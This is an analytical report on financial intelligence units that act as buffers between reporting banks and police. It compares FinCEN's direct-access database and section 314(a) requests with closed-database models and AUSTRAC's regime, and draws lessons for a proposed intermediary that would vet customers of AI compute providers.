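# Financial intelligence units as buffers between banks and police, and what their record implies for vetting cloud compute customers

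## What financial intelligence units do and what a buffer is meant to achieve

A financial intelligence unit (FIU) is the national office that receives reports of suspicious financial activity from banks and other businesses, analyses them, and passes the results to police, prosecutors and other authorities. The IMF and World Bank's *Financial Intelligence Units* (2004), a handbook for governments setting up such an office, dates the first ones to the early 1990s. Governments had begun pursuing drug money and found that their police could see little of what happened inside banks. The Egmont Group, the international association of FIUs, now has 182 members.

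Some countries put their new financial intelligence unit (FIU) inside the police. Others wanted the FIU to be a buffer that stands between the banks and the police and decides what the police receive. The record of these buffers is also relevant to companies that rent out computing capacity, including the chips used to train and run AI models (compute providers). These companies know things about their customers that a regulator might want to know, but neither they nor their customers would willingly give the state those records. A compute-vetting intermediary, a proposed body that would check the customers and tell regulators its conclusions but not the underlying data, would offer a way around this. Banks have worked under a similar arrangement for more than thirty years.

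### One report, from alert to police desk

In an invented case, the owner of a small tile-importing firm pays cash into the firm's account eleven times in three weeks, each time a little under 10,000 euros. He then wires 96,000 euros to a trading company abroad that has no visible connection with tiles. The bank's monitoring software raises an alert. A compliance officer reviews the account, finds no explanation, and has a suspicion but no evidence of a crime.

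The bank is a reporting entity, a business that the law obliges to report. Under the international rule, as the Egmont Group summarises it, the bank need only suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds come from crime or relate to terrorism, and it must then report promptly. So the officer files a suspicious-activity report, or SAR. (Names vary by country, and international texts use "suspicious transaction report".) If the owner had paid in all the cash at once, many countries would also have required a threshold report, which is due whenever a transaction meets a fixed criterion, such as a cash sum, whether or not anyone is suspicious. Threshold reports can far outnumber reports of suspicion. In 2003, according to the IMF and World Bank, Slovenia's FIU received 31,217 reports of large cash transactions and 79 reports of suspicion.

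The bank may not tell the tile importer that it has reported him, because a warning (a "tip-off") would give him time to move the money. The law also protects an officer who reports in good faith and turns out to be wrong, though the extent of that protection varies by country. Belgium ruled out civil, criminal and disciplinary proceedings. When the handbook appeared, the Netherlands withheld protection from damages claims where it was plausible, all things considered, that the bank should not have made the disclosure. A bank that fails to report can be reprimanded, fined or stripped of its licence, and in some countries the person responsible can go to prison. A cautious bank will therefore file when in doubt. This leads to defensive reporting, in which banks file weak reports chiefly to avoid being punished for missing one they should have filed.

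At the FIU, an analyst checks the names, addresses and telephone numbers in the report against what the unit already holds. The importer's telephone number also appears in a SAR that another bank filed eight months earlier about a used-car dealer. The company register lists the same director for both firms, and customs records show that the importer has brought in no tiles this year. The analyst asks the second bank for its account records, which the law in many countries allows, and sends a query to the FIU of the country where the 96,000 euros went. The FIU then sends the police fraud squad the file, of which the original SAR is now only a small part. This step is called dissemination, the FIU's own decision to send a report or an analysis to another agency.

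Suppose instead that the customs records show a container of tiles every month, and the trading company proves to be the manufacturer's sales office. The analyst closes the matter without telling the police, but the report stays on file. Many FIUs keep such reports, which the handbook calls "sleeping data", and go back to them months or years later when a new report matches.

The detective might also have found the SAR without the analyst's help. In some countries, police and other agencies have direct access, the right to search raw reports without the FIU deciding on each one, so a detective could look up the importer's deposits the morning after the bank files. In others, the reports sit in a closed database that only the FIU can search, and the detective sees the deposits only if an analyst finds them worth sending.

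### What the international standard requires

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that writes the rules against money laundering, did not tell countries to establish an FIU until 2003. In its 1990 recommendations, it had told banks to report to "competent authorities" without defining the term. The current rule is Recommendation 29 in the set that FATF (2012) adopted and has since amended many times. FATF's published list of amendments, which runs to February 2025, shows no change to Recommendation 29, and the change that FATF (2026) announced in June concerned sanctions and humanitarian aid.

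The text, which FATF's Caribbean sister body reproduces in full in CFATF's *Recommendation 29*, gives an FIU three core functions.

- Receipt: the FIU is the central agency for reports from reporting entities. These must include SARs, and they include threshold reports where national law requires them.
- Analysis: the FIU should add value to what it receives. It may study each report singly or concentrate on a selection, depending on volume. Software may help but cannot fully replace human judgement.
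- Dissemination: the FIU should be able to send out information and the results of its analysis, both on its own initiative, where there are grounds to suspect a crime, and in answer to a request.

Two details in the interpretive note matter for a buffer. The FIU should be selective in what it sends on its own initiative, so that recipients can concentrate on relevant cases. When the police request information, the decision whether to analyse or send it "should remain with the FIU". Direct access is hard to reconcile with either provision, because an agency that searches the raw reports itself needs neither the FIU's selection nor its consent. Recommendation 29 does not mention direct access and is explicitly neutral between models of FIU, so countries have been able to choose whether to allow it.

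The Egmont Group, named after the Brussels palace where a number of FIUs met in 1995, runs a secure network through which its members exchange information. It does not conduct investigations. Applicants must meet its definition of an FIU to join. In November 2025 the members endorsed a revised charter, Egmont Group (2025), with eighteen requirements for an independent unit. Under these requirements, an FIU must be able to decide which cases to close, which agencies receive its intelligence and in what form, and which requests to answer. A unit housed within a larger agency must prevent that agency from accessing its data, including by using separate servers and premises. Existing members have until 30 November 2028 to comply, provided they can show that they are working on it.

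### Four models, and one that Egmont calls a buffer

The Egmont Group's *Financial Intelligence Units*, a short guide on the group's website, sorts FIUs into four models. An administrative FIU is a central authority outside the police and the courts, often in a finance ministry, a central bank or a regulator. It receives reports and passes disclosures to prosecutors. A law-enforcement FIU sits within or beside the police system. A judicial FIU is part of the judicial branch, usually under the public prosecutor, who can freeze an account or order a search at once; the handbook's examples are Cyprus and Luxembourg. A hybrid FIU combines elements of at least two of the other models.

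Egmont uses the word "buffer" only for the administrative model, but the Council of Europe's *Financial Intelligence Units* describes FIUs in general, including police-run units, as intermediaries between private firms and law enforcement.

According to the handbook, the buffer exists because a bank seldom has hard evidence that a problematic customer is a criminal. The bank therefore hesitates to go straight to the police, for fear that its suspicion will become an accusation based on a misreading of the facts. The administrative FIU takes over the suspicion, tries to substantiate it, and passes the case on only if it succeeds. The law usually sets narrow limits on what such a unit may disclose, to keep the banks' information confidential. The handbook notes that some people call these units "closed-box" FIUs.

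The IMF and World Bank list several advantages for this model. Banks deal with a neutral, technically competent office and have no direct institutional link with the police. They report with more confidence when they know that the FIU will pass on only cases of money laundering or terrorist financing, and that these cases will rest on its analysis rather than the bank's limited view. The FIU can also exchange information easily with foreign FIUs of every type. The model has disadvantages too. The police may act late, after the money has gone or the suspect has left. The FIU usually lacks the powers that police and courts have to obtain evidence. Unless it is truly independent, it is also more open to direct supervision by politicians.

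The law-enforcement model has largely the opposite advantages. The country need not build a new agency, the police react faster and make the fullest use of the reports, and the analysts have ready access to criminal intelligence and channels such as Interpol. The disadvantages lie in the relationship with the banks. Police officers are not natural contacts for banks and may lack the financial expertise to talk with them. Banks may withhold a report if a transaction is "no more than 'suspicious'" or if detectives could use the report to investigate any crime. According to the handbook, such units also tend to care more about investigation than prevention, usually receive no reports of cash transactions above a set threshold, and often have to open a formal investigation to see bank records beyond the reported transactions.

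These lists record the judgement of experienced officials. The handbook does not measure how much banks withhold from police units, and its figures do not obviously support the worry that they do. Its British example, a unit inside a police intelligence service, received about 100,000 reports in 2003, while Slovenia's administrative unit received 79. Britain has some thirty times as many people, so its unit received around forty times as many reports per head. The size of London's financial sector and the penalties for not reporting may explain most of that difference, but placing the unit inside a police service clearly did not stop banks from reporting.

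The handbook warns that its classification is "to a certain degree, arbitrary", and it lists Jersey and Guernsey both as law-enforcement units and as hybrids. It put the United States, Australia, Canada and the Netherlands in the administrative group, and the United Kingdom and Germany among the police units. Two of those six have changed category since. The "administrative" label describes where a unit sits in the government, not who can read the information it holds. The United States and Canada were both in that group in 2004, yet they differ about as much as two countries can on whether the police may search the raw reports.

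### Three jobs that go by one name

The term "buffer" covers three different jobs: protecting the bank that reports, checking the bank's suspicion, and keeping innocent customers' data from the police. A country can do any one of these without the others.

The job the handbook discusses most is protecting the bank, and much of that protection does not depend on the FIU standing between banks and police. Immunity for reports made in good faith, a ban on tipping off and a duty of confidentiality on staff would all work in a police unit. An administrative FIU also puts distance between the bank and the police, so the compliance officer can tell herself, and a customer's lawyer if necessary, that she reported something puzzling to an analyst and accused nobody. France adds another buffer for lawyers, who send their reports to the president of the bar association, who reviews them and forwards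 the relevant ones to the FIU. Transparency International's *Financial intelligence units*, a summary of the anti-corruption group's study of 20 countries, accepts that the aim is to protect professional secrecy but warns of delay and of reports being filtered before the FIU sees them.

How well an FIU can test a suspicion depends on what its analysts can look up. In a French case that Transparency International describes, payments to a mayor passed as funding for local sports organisations and looked legitimate one by one. The alleged scheme became visible only when the FIU connected several accounts, payment routes and beneficiaries, which no single bank could have done. But only eight of the 20 FIUs in the study have direct access to tax records, and eleven to law-enforcement databases. A police unit may well be better at testing suspicions, since it starts with the criminal intelligence.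 When reports arrive faster than analysts can read them, the handbook allows for the FIU to rank them by its own criteria and deal with the most important. The rest are stored without anyone having tested the suspicion in them.

Of the three jobs, only keeping innocent customers' data from the police requires denying them direct access to the FIU's database. An FIU fails at this job completely if every detective can search the database, however good its analysts are and however well protected its relationship with the banks is. The law must also limit what may leave the database. Under this limit, which lawyers call the specialty principle, the authorities may use information from reporting entities only for a defined purpose, such as combating money laundering. Such limits weaken over time. Slovenia's law of October 2001 let the FIU pass documentation to the police and prosecutors only on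 suspicion of money laundering, but nine months later an amendment added corruption, criminal association and every offense carrying five years or more in prison. The European Union wrote the principle into its first money-laundering directive in 1991 and deleted it in 2001. Belgium kept a narrower rule, under which the FIU sends a file to the prosecutor when its examination reveals a "serious indication" of money laundering or terrorist financing. But even a strict rule applies only when the FIU passes on a file, and in many countries a prosecutor who has the file may bring whatever charges the facts support.

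A closed database keeps the innocent tile importer's affairs from the police, but not from the state. The FIU keeps the report about him among its dormant data, and he has no way of knowing it is there.

### Four measures

To compare FIUs on these jobs one needs figures, and four are useful.

The exposure share is the share of all reports that outside agencies can read without a decision by the FIU. It measures how far the unit keeps customers' data from the police, and is 100 per cent under full direct access. The dissemination share is the share of all reports that the FIU sends on after examining them. Yield is the share of reports, or of disseminated reports, that contribute to an investigation or another defined result. Delay is the time from when a bank files a report to when an investigator can read it.

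Each figure depends on what is being counted. If Slovenia's FIU had sent on all 79 of its SARs in 2003, its dissemination share would have been 100 per cent of SARs, but about a quarter of one per cent of SARs and cash reports together. A single file sent to the police may also draw on a dozen reports, so comparing the number of files with the number of reports can make an FIU seem to filter out more reports than it does.

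Yield is the hardest to interpret because it depends on the police as well as the FIU. A low yield may mean bad analysis or a fraud squad too busy to use good analysis. Transparency International found that authorities in some countries use up to 97 per cent of the intelligence they request from the FIU but as little as 3 per cent of what it sends them unasked. A detective who asks about a suspect already has a case in which to use the answer, whereas unrequested intelligence has to compete with existing cases, even though a buffer exists to pick out such intelligence. The Egmont Group's *EUII Group Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026), which compares countries' ratings for cooperation and for the use of financial intelligence, likewise found that highly rated countries often use FIU material systematically in investigations and prosecutions, while low-rated countries appear to underuse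 it.

Delay matters most while the money is still in the account. Some FIUs can hold a payment while they work (Slovenia's could do so for up to 72 hours), but seven of the 20 FIUs in Transparency International's study have no power to suspend a transaction.

A unit can do well on one measure and badly on another. Consider two invented FIUs that each receive 10,000 SARs a year.

| | Unit A: closed database | Unit B: police search directly |
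|---|---|---|
| Reports open to police without an FIU decision | 0 | 9,500 |
| **Exposure share** | 0% | 95% |
| Reports the FIU sends on | 500 | 300 |
| **Dissemination share** | 5% | 3% |
| Disseminated reports that help an investigation | 200 | 60 |
| **Yield per disseminated report** | 40% | 20% |
| All reports that help an investigation | 200 | 1,200 |
| **Yield per report received** | 2% | 12% |
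| **Typical delay** | 90 days | 1 day |

Unit A exposes only the people its analysts pick out, and two in five of the reports it sends prove useful, but it is slow. Unit B's analysts are worse at choosing, but its police get six times as many useful reports, and get them the next day. They can also read at least 8,300 reports that help no investigation, many of them presumably about people like the honest tile importer. A minister who cares about privacy could use these figures to call Unit A a success and Unit B a failure, while one who cares about convictions could use them to argue the opposite.

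If banks in the two countries file similar reports, Unit A's database holds about 1,000 reports that would have helped an investigation but that no investigator has read. Unit A's own statistics would not reveal them.

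## FinCEN in the United States, where agencies search the raw reports

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, is the American FIU. The IMF and World Bank classify it as an administrative unit, the type that Egmont calls a buffer. But 464 outside agencies can search the reports it holds, and an investigator at one of them can open a SAR that nobody at FinCEN has read.

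FinCEN's powers come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which lets the Treasury require banks and other businesses to keep records and file reports. The Treasury Secretary has delegated authority to administer the act to FinCEN's director, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). FinCEN therefore writes the reporting rules, stores the reports and fines businesses that break the rules. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* records more than 1.3 billion dollars in civil penalties for that fiscal year (October 2024 to September 2025). The Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* puts the bureau's resources for the same year at about 299.5 million dollars.

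An American bank must file a SAR when transactions of 5,000 dollars or more give it reason to suspect a crime or an attempt to evade the act, or when they have no apparent lawful purpose and the bank can find no reasonable explanation for them. It must also file a currency transaction report, the main American threshold report, when someone moves more than 10,000 dollars in cash in a day. If the tile importer in the earlier example had banked in Ohio and deposited dollars, his eleven deposits just under the limit would have looked like "structuring", which means splitting cash to avoid the threshold report. Structuring is itself a reason to file a SAR.

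Under the law, all these reports should be highly useful in criminal, tax and regulatory matters, or in intelligence work against terrorism. An American tax investigator may therefore use a SAR in an ordinary tax case.

### Approving the agency, not the report

A report can reach an American investigator in two ways. FinCEN's analysts can study a subject and send their analysis to an agency, much as the analyst did in the tile importer's case. Or the investigator can search for the report himself, under an agreement between FinCEN and his agency.

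To get such an agreement, an agency writes to FinCEN explaining why it needs the data. FinCEN's staff decide whether the need is sufficient and fits the purposes of the act, but they do not vet the individual reports. If they approve the request, the two sides sign a memorandum of understanding that limits what users may search for and makes the agency responsible for supervising them. A coordinator within the agency decides which employees receive access.

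Most agencies use BSA Search, a web application on FinCEN's portal. Users search the complete database by entering a name, an address or an identification number, or by uploading a list of them. FinCEN can see which reports users open.

A few federal agencies have a second form of access, which FinCEN once called bulk data and now calls Agency Integrated Access. They download the reports into their own systems, where they can combine them with their own records and run more complex analyses than the portal allows. Nine agencies had agreements for this access in March 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). They included the FBI, Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The Drug Enforcement Administration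 had asked to join them.

FinCEN does not track what happens to the downloaded copies. The agreements require each agency to keep its own log of who opens what, and the logs are not comparable. When GAO tried to add them up, it could not combine the FBI's data with the rest because the FBI had not supplied the reports' identification numbers. Data from an older ICE system also lacked them. The IRS log records an access whenever an agent loads a page that draws on several sources, so it cannot show whether the agent looked at the report.

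The copies have many more users than the portal. In 2019 about 14,000 people outside FinCEN could search through the portal, while 11 agencies with copies had given access to about 35,000. Those figures come from the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026), which found that FinCEN had kept loose control over the arrangement:

- FinCEN had no record of why it began to offer copies, and none of how it had assessed each agency's request.
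- Its own rules required it to reconsider each agency's need at least every five years. The auditors found no evidence that it had done so.
- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator, received copies for more than ten years without a signed agreement. FinCEN cut it off in 2022.
- One internal list showed 13 agencies with copies and another showed 14. The true number was 11.
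- Agencies were still searching under 32 memoranda that dated from before 2001 and lacked later safeguards, such as FinCEN's right to inspect an agency on site. FinCEN's staff said that the memoranda needed no updating because their substance had not changed. The auditors disagreed, though they noted that the same safeguards appear in separate security rules, updated in 2018, which the agencies had to follow.

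Most of this evidence describes the situation in 2019, and FinCEN told the auditors that it had since changed its approach. It said it had assessed each agency that signed a new agreement for copies in the past year, would reassess them every five years, and had updated more than 70 per cent of its memoranda. The auditors had not yet verified these statements.

The same audit found a rule that would have required something like a buffer. In the public notice describing its database, FinCEN had promised to review each record whenever anyone retrieved it, to see whether the record should stay in the system or needed correcting. Its staff did not do these reviews when outside agencies retrieved records, and officials said they planned to delete the promise from the notice.

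FinCEN wants outside agencies to search the reports more. According to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), one of the bureau's goals is for law enforcement to use them as much as possible. Police forces without a memorandum can ask FinCEN or a state coordinator to run a search for them, but GAO estimated that few local forces did so in 2018, and it criticised FinCEN for having no written plan to reach them. Under FATF's standard, FIUs should be selective, but the main complaint from GAO, Congress's auditor, was that too few police were searching the reports.

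### Sixty-four million searches and 540 analyses

FinCEN's figures for fiscal 2025 give a sense of how little of the traffic passes through its own analysts.

| Fiscal year 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| SARs | 4.8 million |
| Currency transaction reports | 21.5 million |
| Analyses that FinCEN provided to law enforcement and other users | about 540 |
| Agencies with BSA Search | 464 |
| Searches in BSA Search | 2.52 million |
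| Searches through integrated access | 61.38 million |

The number of searches cannot be compared directly with the number of analyses, so the totals do not show that outside agencies do more than 100,000 times as much work as FinCEN. An agent looking into one man may run five searches, for his name, two other spellings of it, his telephone number and his company. Some searches find nothing and others find hundreds of reports. FinCEN's total also does not separate searches that people typed from those that agency software ran. An analysis, by contrast, is a finished piece of work that may draw on many reports.

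FinCEN's analysts would do only a small part of the work even if each of their analyses drew on hundreds of reports. The agencies that entered cases for FinCEN's annual law-enforcement awards had reviewed 16,172 reports in 37 cases, or about 437 per case, and these were presumably large and successful investigations. If each of FinCEN's 540 analyses drew on as many, they would together have used about 236,000 reports. That is less than one per cent of the year's SARs and currency transaction reports combined, or about five per cent of SARs if every report used were a SAR. FinCEN does not publish the actual number, so the share of reports it disseminates is unknown.

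The exposure share is much easier to estimate. BSA Search covers the complete database, apart from certain sensitive records that FinCEN suppresses, so the share is close to 100 per cent. The memoranda allow detectives to search only for official duties, but the tile importer's report still counts towards the share because a detective can open it before FinCEN has made any decision about it.

The agencies therefore do the selection that a buffer would do. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate financial markets, each have a team that searches the reports for possible offences. IRS investigators have run projects that mine cash reports for tax fraud, pandemic-relief fraud and money laundering through casinos. These teams know what to look for, perhaps better than a central analyst would, but they answer to agencies whose purpose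 is to bring cases.

### Starting a case and helping one along

Investigators value the reports. For its 2020 study, GAO surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, Homeland Security Investigations, IRS Criminal Investigation, the Secret Service and the offices of US Attorneys. More than 72 per cent said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, with a margin of error of at most three percentage points. They most often found the reports useful for identifying new subjects or expanding an open investigation. FinCEN recorded searches for about 133,000 cases in 2018, 31 per cent more than in 2014.

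GAO designed its large survey to represent the whole staff of the six bodies. But it asked people whether they used the reports and did not measure whether the reports changed the outcome. FinCEN's own satisfaction survey is weaker evidence. In fiscal 2025, 91 per cent of about 1,400 respondents who search the data found it valuable, but FinCEN notes in a footnote that the response rate was below 80 per cent and that nobody had checked whether non-respondents differed from respondents.

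IRS Criminal Investigation is one of the few agencies that record how their cases began. In fiscal 2025 its agents searched the reports in 94 per cent of their cases. In 88.6 per cent of the cases they opened, the main subject had at least one report on file. But only 11.7 per cent of the investigations began with a report. About one investigation in ten began with a SAR, and about one in a hundred with a currency transaction report.

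The gap between 88.6 and 11.7 per cent matters a good deal to the case for direct access. Suppose a detective who is already investigating the tile importer for customs fraud looks him up and discovers an account at a second bank. The report has helped, perhaps decisively, but because the detective knew whom to ask about, an FIU with a closed database could have given him the same answer on request, though he would have had to wait for it. If nobody yet suspects the importer, someone has to notice his report among 4.8 million others. A buffer exists to do this. The American figures show only that most IRS cases start in some other way, not whether the 540 central analyses and the agencies' own teams are good at finding such reports.

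Agencies tend to present the looser connection. FinCEN says that 88.6 per cent of the investigations that the IRS recommended for prosecution over three years involved a subject with a report on file, and that 98 per cent of these cases ended in conviction. It is hard to judge the reports' value from that conviction rate without knowing the rate in the remaining cases. Across five programmes, the FBI could link between 15 per cent (international terrorism) and 48 per cent (organised-crime drug cases) of its active investigations to a SAR or a currency transaction report. A link seems to mean that the subject appears in one of these reports, which would be true of many people who run a shop that takes cash.

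Law-enforcement agencies open few of the currency transaction reports they can search. Businesses filed 167 million of these reports from fiscal 2014 to 2023, and GAO's 2024 study found that agencies had accessed about 5.4 per cent of them through FinCEN's portal in that period. Even for reports from 2014, which had been available longest, the share was only 7.6 per cent. GAO had comparable data on the agencies' internal systems only for 2023. That year, investigators accessed less than three per cent of the whole decade's reports through the portal and those systems combined.

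These shares could overstate or understate how many reports are read. A user can download up to 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, and each still counts as accessed. A user can also read a report's main details in the search results without opening it, and the portal does not record that. Officials at two agencies that use the data heavily told GAO that their investigators would normally open a relevant report. Reports that name many parties turn up more often because they match more searches. Investigators accessed just over half of those with more than 50 parties in 2023.

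The finding applies to cash reports, most of which describe lawful business, and not to SARs, which banks file because something looks wrong. It is still relevant to how much data the government needs to hold. The 10,000-dollar threshold dates from 1972, and GAO calculated that adjusting it for inflation, to about 72,880 dollars in 2023, would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014.

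Law-enforcement officials resist that conclusion. They told GAO that criminals know about the threshold and change their behaviour to stay below it, which exposes them to a SAR for structuring. On this view, cash reports can be useful even if no one opens them. Officials also said that the reports can be more accurate than other sources. A bank's own records may show only that a company deposited money, while the cash report may name the person who carried it in. Still, most agencies appear to have had an alternative. GAO surveyed the 327 law-enforcement agencies with direct access, and 60 per cent replied. An estimated 90 per cent could have used SARs if cash reports had been unavailable, and 64 per cent could have done so about as efficiently.

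Few agencies other than the IRS could say whether their use of the reports led to indictments or convictions, a gap GAO had already described in 2022.

### Section 314(a): the question goes to the banks

Section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, also lets investigators find out where a suspect banks without receiving everyone else's records.

The agency sends FinCEN the suspect's name and identifying details. It must certify that it has credible evidence that the person may be engaged in terrorism or money laundering. FinCEN's staff review the request and post it on a secure portal, and banks and other institutions search their accounts and transactions for a match. According to FinCEN's *314a Supporting Statement* (2025), institutions have two weeks to report any matches and do not reply if they find none. A match is only a lead, and the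 investigator still needs a subpoena or other legal instrument to see any bank statements.

In fiscal 2025, 114 agencies made 1,065 requests, 1,007 about money laundering and 58 about terrorism, covering 6,883 subjects. FinCEN's network reached 13,887 institutions, which returned 64,259 matches, about nine per subject. The government did not learn who the institutions' other customers were. If every institution checked every subject, they ran about 96 million checks, and roughly one in 1,500 produced a match.

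This protects bystanders far better than BSA Search, in which the government already holds reports on them before anyone asks. It does less for the person named, because one request can reveal every institution where he keeps an account, and thousands of compliance departments learn that investigators are interested in him. No judge approves the request, so the protection depends on the agency's certificate and FinCEN's review of it.

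At first, the inconvenience of searching also limited use of the tool. In NPR's *How the White House is targeting the left using a post-9/11 playbook* (2026), Jamal El-Hindi, a former FinCEN official, says that in the early years the bureau worried chiefly about overwhelming the banks. It expected investigators to keep the tool for serious and urgent matters in which they might have exhausted other means. Officials gave little or no thought to misuse. Searching has since become quicker and cheaper for banks. By NPR's count, agencies had made nearly 9,600 requests by the end of September 2026, 32 per cent of them in the last three fiscal years. That is about 1,000 a year, up from some 300 a year over the previous two decades.

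Much of the growth may simply reflect the government's decision to make drug cartels a priority. Money laundering accounted for 7,856 of the 8,786 requests up to the end of March 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026). Jason Blazakis, who used to run the State Department's office for terrorist designations and finance, told NPR that cartels probably account for the jump in money-laundering requests. He also expects that part of the overall increase comes from the administration's scrutiny of left-wing protesters.

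A Minnesota prosecution of 15 people who had protested against immigration enforcement provides some evidence for the second explanation. NPR reports that, according to court filings, Homeland Security Investigations made a request about the Service Employees International Union, one of the country's largest unions. A defence lawyer says that other documents point to a similar request about the Communications Workers of America. Talking Points Memo's *DHS Brings PATRIOT Act Tool to Bear in NSPM-7 Investigation* describes emails in which agents discuss the matches they had received, but the emails do not include the names they had searched for. Internally, the department described the inquiry as a terrorism investigation. Neither FinCEN nor the department would tell NPR what suspected crime had justified the requests about the unions.

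Without the certificates, an outsider cannot tell whether the agents had credible evidence. FinCEN is supposed to review each of these requests, but the public knows of the ones in this case only because a defendant's lawyer obtained the papers. Investigators can search the database directly without such a review.

### What the Constitution leaves open

Police can read these reports about a person without involving a court, although they would normally need legal authority to obtain his bank records. Current constitutional law gives little support to objections on this ground.

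In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents had obtained a defendant's records from two banks using subpoenas that he called defective. The Supreme Court held that he could not object under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. It reasoned that the records belonged to the banks, and that a customer who reveals his affairs to a bank takes the risk that the bank will pass them on to the government. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Two years later, Congress gave customers some protection by statute but exempted reports that banks are legally required to file. In 2018 the Court refused to extend the doctrine to mobile phone location records but did not overrule *Miller*.

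The US Constitution, then, does not require a buffer, and whether agencies may search raw SARs is up to Congress and the Treasury. Critics who accept this still have a case. In *Miller*, agents sought one man's records because they suspected him, whereas a database that gains tens of millions of reports a year covers people whom no one suspected of anything beyond a large cash payment. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, also complained to Talking Points Memo that an internal request under section 314(a) can reveal a lot about a person without a court order or subpoena.

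Law-enforcement agencies answer that a SAR or a cash report gives them a place to start, and that they use the formal tools later, when they want the underlying records. They told GAO that without the reports they would often need more time and more staff to get the same information. In 2020 they also told GAO that higher reporting thresholds would leave them with less intelligence and harm their investigations. Their argument is strongest when a search connects people whom a detective had no reason to connect. It is a weaker argument for keeping every report open to every approved agency, since it would apply equally well if FinCEN ran the searches and sent back the results. That would cause delays, however, and they could be very long at 64 million searches a year.

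Secrecy can also fail inside the FIU. In September 2020 BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, an investigation based on more than 2,100 leaked SARs covering some two trillion dollars in transactions. The stories showed that large banks kept moving money for customers they had reported. In 2021 a court sentenced Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN, to six months in prison for giving SARs to a BuzzFeed reporter. Because she worked at FinCEN, she would have had access to the database even if it had been closed to outside agencies. The leak is therefore better evidence of the risk of keeping any large store of reports than of the risk of giving agencies direct access.

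### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The largest reform under way is a rule FinCEN proposed on 7 April 2026, which covers what banks and other businesses must do before they report. It concerns their programmes to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. Under the rule, programmes would be judged by their effectiveness, and businesses would direct more of their attention to riskier customers and activities, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. FinCEN accepts that no business can detect and report every illicit transaction.

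The comment period ended on 9 June. On 26 October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, still described the rule as a proposal. By then the Federal Reserve had proposed a matching rule, under which its examiners would pursue "significant or systemic" failures and leave minor technical ones alone. If the final rules keep that approach, banks could have less reason to report defensively, because they would have less to fear from missing one report. But Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* notes that the proposal would not change the requirements for SARs and cash reports, the agencies' disclosure of how they use them, or section 314(a). FinCEN's rule would take effect a year after the agency issued the final version.

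Changes to database access have been mainly administrative. Besides the new agreements for copies, FinCEN has closed a scheme that let users from 11 agencies search on computers at its offices. None of the 11 agencies had signed a memorandum for that access. FinCEN moved these users to other forms of access, so the closure may not have reduced the number of people who can search.

The contents of the reports may change more than the list of agencies that can read them. ABC News' *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (2026) describes a June 2026 Treasury advisory that steers banks to flag signs that a customer may lack legal immigration status. The Treasury also let banks share information about suspected customers with one another more freely and for more reasons, including a customer's use of a taxpayer number that undocumented workers often hold.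 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the advisory "does not ask banks to become immigration officers". However, ICE is one of the agencies with its own copy of FinCEN's data, so if a bank files a SAR because of the advisory, ICE's agents can find it without FinCEN deciding to share it.

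## AUSTRAC in Australia, regulator and shared database

The Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre (AUSTRAC) is Australia's FIU and also regulates the businesses that report to it. It lets outside agencies search its database directly, as FinCEN does. But Australian law requires businesses to report every transfer of money into or out of the country, so the database consists mostly of payments that nobody found suspicious.

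### One agency for reports and penalties

AUSTRAC opened in 1989 as the Cash Transaction Reports Agency, and the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act 2006 greatly widened its role. For 2013–14 it budgeted similar amounts for its two jobs, with 29.6 million Australian dollars for regulation and 31.5 million for intelligence, according to *AUSTRAC's Administration of its Financial Intelligence Function* (2013), an audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO).

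In its annual report for 2024–25, AUSTRAC (2025) counted 19,374 reporting entities, including banks, bookmakers, bullion dealers, money-transfer companies and cryptocurrency exchanges. AUSTRAC receives their reports and can also act against businesses that report late or not at all. That year it took the betting company Entain to court, alleging serious and systemic failures, and issued the exchange Cointree with penalty notices totalling $75,120 for allegedly filing suspicious matter reports late. AUSTRAC therefore acts as a buffer between compliance officers and the police, but its own enforcement powers give compliance officers a reason to report defensively.

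Combining the two jobs lets AUSTRAC act on what its analysts find without waiting for a prosecution. In September 2024 it set up a taskforce on cryptocurrency cash machines. The taskforce looked into selected customers and linked about 85 per cent of their transactions to crime, though that figure doesn't describe users in general. AUSTRAC limited cash deposits and withdrawals at the machines to 5,000 dollars, required scam warnings, and refused to renew one operator's registration.

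### Every transfer abroad

Australian businesses file three main kinds of report, including the "suspicious matter report", Australia's name for a SAR. The figures come from AUSTRAC's 2024–25 annual report, the latest listed on its *Annual reports* page.

| Report | Trigger | Number, 2024–25 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious matter report | Suspicion | 452,951 | 0.2% |
| Threshold transaction report | Cash of 10,000 dollars or more | 2,038,848 | 0.9% |
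| International transfer report | Any transfer into or out of Australia | 232,154,349 | 98.9% |

Together these come to about nine times the number of SARs and currency transaction reports that American businesses filed in fiscal 2025, though Australia has less than a tenth of the United States' population. One year's total is only a rough guide, because transfer reports fell by 41 per cent in 2024–25, from about 393 million the year before.

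If the tile importer had banked in Brisbane, his bank would have filed a transfer report on his wire to the trading company even if it had found the wire normal. It would also have reported every payment to a genuine tile manufacturer and the money he sends each month to a daughter studying in Lisbon. Suppose every SAR in 2024–25 named a different customer and each of these customers made ten international transfers. Those transfers would account for about two per cent of the transfer reports, and the other 98 per cent would concern people whom no bank had reported as suspicious that year.

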